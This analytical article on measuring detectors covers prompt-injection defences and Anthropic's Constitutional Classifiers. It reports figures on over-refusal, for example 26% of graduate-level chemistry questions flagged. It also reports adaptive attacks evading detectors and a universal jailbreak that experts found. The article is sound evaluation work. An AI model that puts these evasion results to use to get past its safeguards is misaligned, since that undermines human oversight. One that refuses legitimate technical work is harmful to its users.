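Attention Tracker looks for signs inside a language model that an injected instruction has drawn its attention away from the original one. On a benchmark of seven language tasks, it caught every existing attack and raised no false alarms. Adaptive attacks got past it between 66% and 96% of the time, depending on how much of the injected text the attacker could change. Every injection that evaded the detector also made the language model do what the attacker wanted.

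On a second benchmark, made from exam questions, Attention Tracker missed 69% of existing attacks and all of the adaptive ones. Its AUC for the existing attacks was 1.00, so a better threshold would have caught nearly all of them. The first benchmark therefore shows the effect of adaptation more clearly, because the threshold worked perfectly there before the attacker adapted. The adaptive tests were small, with about 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second.

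Jia and colleagues also retested StruQ and SecAlign, the two defensive fine-tuning methods. In earlier tests, which relied mainly on a single injected sentence, optimised attacks succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and never against SecAlign. The new tests used many injected tasks and measured the attacks' success on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence and benchmark | Existing optimised attack | Adaptive version |
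|---|---|---|
| StruQ, language tasks | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| StruQ, exam questions | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign, language tasks | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| SecAlign, exam questions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In most rows, the existing attack accounts for most of the rise from the original figures. A wider range of injected tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than adaptation, although other differences between the old and new tests may have contributed.

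Adapting an attack to a particular defence doesn't necessarily make it stronger. The researchers also adapted a simpler, hand-written attack, and the adapted version scored slightly lower than the original against SecAlign on both benchmarks. A worst-case result should include both versions.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

Some attackers want a detector to flag harmless inputs. An attacker might alter a rival's advertisement so that a filter blocks it, or send so many suspicious-looking files that analysts stop reading the alerts. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to abandon a detector, which would also help an attacker who wants to get harmful inputs through later.

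Most tests ignore attacks that make harmless inputs look malicious. Carlini and colleagues say that in malware detection, making a harmless program look malicious "may be uninteresting" to defenders. The joint rule can't measure these attacks because it counts any flagged attacked input as handled. An attacker could get a genuine photograph blocked by altering it, even if the tamper detector were perfect.

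For a content detector, a tester can measure how often an attacker can cause a false alarm:

Worst-case false-alarm rate = benign inputs that some permitted change gets flagged / all benign inputs

A detector's false alarm rate on attacked real photographs can be very different from its rate on clean ones. Before adversarial training, Sun and colleagues' face detector called 5.7% of clean CelebA photographs fake, but 100% of attacked ones.

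Adversarial training on harmful inputs alone can make false-alarm attacks easier. In the earlier message-filter example, benign training messages scored between 0 and 6, and training lowered the threshold from 8 to 7. Suppose an attacker can raise a benign message's score by up to 3. Before training, the attacker could get any benign message scoring above 5 flagged, and after training, any scoring above 4. If benign scores are spread evenly, the vulnerable share doubles from one sixth to one third, while the false-alarm rate on unaltered training messages stays at zero.

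To find this weakness, a tester has to search for changes that make the detector flag benign inputs. A test that alters its benign inputs with random misspellings would probably miss most of these changes.

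## Deciding whether the gain is worth the false alarms

Whether 30 more points of detection are worth 6 more points of false alarms depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, then

Expected cost per input = p × (1 − T) × M + (1 − p) × F × A

Here p is the prevalence, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. M is the damage from a missed attack minus the cost of dealing with a caught one.

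Suppose a false alarm costs $1. The table gives the total cost of errors in the worked example, for 10,000 inputs at 1% prevalence.

| Cost of a miss | No detector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $598 | $892 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $2,198 | $1,292 |

Adversarial training lowers the total cost when

M / A > [(1 − p) / p] × ΔF / ΔT

In the example, ΔF/ΔT is 0.2, so at 1% prevalence the right side of the condition is 99 × 0.2, and training is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 0.1% prevalence, a miss has to be about 200 times as harmful. When the two errors are equally harmful, the condition gives the break-even point for accuracy.

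If each miss costs $50, training saves $906, but lowering the old detector's threshold might have saved most of that. If the old detector could catch 88% of attacks at an 8% false-alarm rate, as the comparison at matched rates assumed, its errors would cost $1,392, and training would save only another $100. A fair cost comparison therefore sets each detector to the threshold where its errors cost the least. A developer can find this point by lowering the threshold as long as each extra catch brings fewer than M/A extra false alarms.

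### The exchange rate inside F1

F1 also trades misses against false alarms, at a rate that nobody chose. Catching one more attack adds 2 to the numerator of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 1 to the denominator, because a true positive replaces a false negative. Each extra false alarm adds 1 to the denominator. A change that brings b extra false alarms per extra catch therefore raises F1 only if 2/(1 + b) is greater than the current F1, or

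b < (2 − F1) / F1

On the evenly split test, the untrained detector has an F1 of 0.741, so training raises F1 only if it adds fewer than about 1.7 false alarms per extra catch. At 1% prevalence, the untrained detector's F1 is 0.335 and the limit is 5.0. Training adds 19.8 false alarms per extra catch there, so F1 falls. But the limit depends on how well the detector already scores and how many attacks the tester included, not on the damage an attack does. Someone who loses $50 per miss and $1 per false alarm would still be better off with the trained detector.

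The F-beta score, a generalisation of F1, lets a tester give recall more weight. The number of extra false alarms that offset one extra detection still depends on the score, as it does with F1, so F-beta doesn't solve the problem.

### False-alarm ceilings

A team can instead set a ceiling on the false-alarm rate and choose the detector and threshold that catch the most attacks under it. This requires no estimate of the prevalence of attacks or of the harm done by a miss or a false alarm, so it suits cases where attackers can change the prevalence at will or where nobody can credibly estimate the harm of a miss. It also suits teams whose reviewers can handle only a limited number of alerts.

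The cost formula suits problems such as card fraud, where a miss has a dollar cost and past records give a usable estimate of prevalence. It weights every false alarm equally, but each additional one does more harm once reviewers fall behind. According to Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false alarms.

A limit on false alarms still implies a judgment about how many false alarms an extra detection is worth. If raising the limit slightly would add eight false alarms for each extra detection, keeping it means that a detection isn't worth eight false alarms, or that nobody has time to review them.

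### Workload on PyPI

Montaruli and colleagues tested their final, adversarially trained package detector at five thresholds on the later 37-day live set, which contained 216 malicious packages. The review times below assume the paper's figure of one minute per alert and include correct alerts as well as false alarms.

| False-alarm setting | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra package found | F1 | Review time per week |
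|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 3.1 | 0.473 | 33 minutes |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 8.0 | 0.306 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 523 | 0.041 | 29 hours |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 1,527 | 0.015 | 87 hours |

The 0.1% setting, which the researchers chose for PyPI's maintainers, finds 2.48 malicious packages a day and raises 2.18 false alarms. The researchers estimate that reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, within the 20 minutes that maintainers said they could spare. But maintainers have to review every alert to find out which are false, and that takes about 33 minutes a week. The 0.05% setting comes much closer to 20 minutes but finds 15 fewer packages.

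F1 is highest at the 0.1% setting, and from there it rises only if a change adds fewer than 3.2 false alarms per extra detection. Moving to 1% adds 8.0, so F1 falls. But it would also nearly double the number of malicious packages found, with about eight minutes of wasted review for each extra one. That seems worthwhile for stopping malware on a public repository. The reason to stay at 0.1% is the shortage of volunteers' time, and with three hours of review a week, 1% would be the better choice. Moving from 1% to 10% is much harder to justify because it would waste nearly nine hours of review per extra package.

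### Workload in a company

The same researchers ran the detector on packages that a multinational software company uses in its products. The company supplied a list of 584 dependencies, which had 1,596 releases over the same 37 days. The researchers wanted a detection rate of 90% here, which had required the 10% setting on PyPI as a whole.

The 2.9% false-alarm rate amounts to 1.24 false alarms a day, whereas a true 10% rate would have meant 4.3. The threshold was based on all PyPI uploads, and the company's dependencies evidently look less like malware than the average upload. Other settings also flagged less than their nominal rates. The 30% setting flagged 8.1% of the company's releases, and the 1% setting flagged 0.13%.

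No one attacked any of these packages during the test, so the test gives no detection rate, and the 97.12% accuracy that the paper reports is just one minus the false-alarm rate. The 90% detection rate on PyPI may not hold there, because an attack on the company would probably arrive as a malicious release of an established package, which could look quite different from malicious packages on PyPI in general.

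The company can still use the cost formula to work out what it would have to assume for the looser setting to be worthwhile. Moving from the 1% setting to the looser 10% setting adds 44 false alarms in 37 days, or about 434 a year. On PyPI, the same change raised the detection rate by 7.4 points. If attackers compromise one of the company's dependencies each year, the looser setting prevents 0.074 misses a year, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 5,900 false alarms. At one minute each, those false alarms would take about 98 hours of work. A breach at a large software company could easily do more harm than that, so the looser setting looks reasonable even if attacks are several times rarer.

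### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The harm from a miss is harder to estimate when the detector guards a language model against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output as it appears. Both are trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The training data also includes disguised requests, so this is a form of adversarial training.

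The researchers set thresholds with ceilings. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points above the unguarded model's rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs;
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat conversations;
- at most 5 points above the unguarded model's rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

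Adding synthetic examples of harmless content to the training data improved robustness by more than 40%. This fits the ceiling method, because a filter that better recognises harmless requests can use a lower threshold without exceeding its false-alarm limits.

The resulting false-alarm rate depends heavily on who is asking.

| Inputs | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|
| 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
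| 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat queries | 3.4% blocked that the model had not refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.5% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, at graduate level | 26% flagged |

The 0.38% increase corresponds to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase wasn't statistically significant. But if both refusal rates come from the same conversations and the same model answers, the filters can only have added refusals, and 19 added refusals put the true increase between roughly 0.2% and 0.6%.

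A graduate chemist could face a false-alarm rate dozens of times higher than the average user's. If conversations like the GPQA questions were blocked at the same 26% rate, they could make up at most about 1.5% of traffic, because a larger share would by itself have added more than 0.38 points. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of the burden on the few who work in the field. Sharma and colleagues found that, at equal robustness, larger filters generally had lower false-alarm rates on both sets of exam questions, so part of the problem seems to be that small filters aren't capable enough at chemistry.

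Each robustness result should be read alongside the false-alarm rate of the system that produced it. In the best-known result, 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a later system that looked only for chemical-weapons content and that the paper tested against automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. In a week-long public demonstration of a system focused on chemical weapons, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

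### What a refusal rate on unlabelled traffic can bound

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor system, measured by running it alongside live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The rate is the share of all queries, harmful or harmless, that the system would have refused. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it, slightly inaccurately, as the refusal rate "on harmless queries".

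The share of traffic flagged, r, is a weighted average of the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

r = pT + (1 − p)F

The overall refusal rate, r, is a weighted average of the refusal rates on harmful and harmless queries, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most r, as long as the system flags harmful queries at least as often as harmless ones. In a million queries, the system would refuse about 500, and at most all of those would be harmless. If half of the refusals were correct, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.025%.

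The refusal rate doesn't set a lower limit on false alarms, and it doesn't measure misses, since a filter that never fires also has a low refusal rate. Labelling a random sample of 400 refused queries would give precision to within about 5 percentage points. The false-alarm rate would then be roughly r × (1 − precision), where r is the refusal rate. Measuring the detection rate is much harder because it requires finding rare harmful queries among those the filter let through.

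Neither generation's figures are enough to calculate an F1, because none comes from a labelled mixture of harmful and harmless queries. The traffic has no labels, the exam questions are all benign, and the tests by human attackers count successful strategies instead of missed queries. Someone could estimate F1 from the older system's 95% detection rate and 0.38% increase in refusals, but would have to guess what share of queries is harmful. F1 would be 0.33 if that share were 0.1% and 0.82 if it were 1%.

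### Two-stage filters

The successor gets its low refusal rate partly by checking suspicious exchanges twice. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on. A false alarm in the first stage therefore usually uses some extra compute but doesn't affect the user.

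If an input must be flagged by both stages before the system refuses it, the rates multiply:

- Detection rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate on the attacks passed to it
- False-alarm rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate on the benign inputs passed to it

A second stage can make an adversarially trained detector with many false alarms worth using. Suppose the second stage catches 98% of the attacks it receives and flags 5% of the benign inputs. With the trained detector from the worked example in front of it, the system catches 88.2% of attacks and flags 0.4% of benign inputs. With the untrained detector, it catches 58.8% and flags 0.1%. At 1% prevalence, training is then worthwhile once a miss is about as harmful as a false alarm, whereas without the second stage a miss had to be 20 times as harmful. Training also adds about 21 second-stage checks for each extra attack caught.

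That calculation optimistically assumes that the second stage works equally well behind either detector. If both stages learn the same shortcut from adversarial training, they will tend to flag the same harmless inputs, and the second check will remove fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of detector.

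The system also can't catch an attack that its first stage lets through, so the first threshold has to be low. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers set this threshold to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

Changing what happens after a flag can also make false alarms less harmful. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 fires, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A harmless question then gets a possibly weaker answer instead of none, which justifies a lower threshold than refusal would. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the safeguards as "tuned first for robustness" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. False alarms can still be a serious problem for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*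 (2026) reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped more than a third of the questions.

### Comparing the two generations

Anthropic's announcement says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model's refusals in a sample of conversations, for a filter aimed at chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries refused by a filter that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

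Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison because they built their own version of the older design. They also tested two intermediate designs. In all three newer designs, the classifier reads the model's output together with the user's input. An attack counts as a serious failure if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

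| System | Traffic refused | Serious failures / attackers' queries | Failures per thousand queries | Computing cost relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Single combined classifier | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

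On these figures, refusals fell by about a third between the older design and the final system. Most of the drop from 0.38% had already appeared when the researchers rebuilt the older design with a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This limit is stricter than those in the 2025 paper, so it probably explains some of the drop. The final system also refuses more than either intermediate design, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less computing power.

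Even the 0.073% and 0.050% figures come from different periods and from traffic to different Claude models. The best comparison would be to run both filters on the same queries and label the queries where they disagree.

The failure rates are less certain because there were so few failures. If the older design and the final system were equally robust, chance alone would still produce a split of 13 to 1 or better for the final system about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each received. Queries also represent different amounts of effort, since one attacker may send thousands while developing a single strategy.

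The testing rules changed as well. Before testing the two-stage version, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The fairest comparisons are therefore between systems tested under the same rules:

- The single combined classifier had about half the failure rate of the older design, with both thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A gap at least this large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.
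- The final system had a lower failure rate than the two-stage version, but with one failure against five, chance would produce a gap like this about half the time.

The filters in these comparisons also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers argue that this matters little because the system's robustness depends mostly on the filter.

Anthropic built these systems, organised the bounty programmes and reports all the figures itself. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat such tests. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper's failure counts don't include that result.
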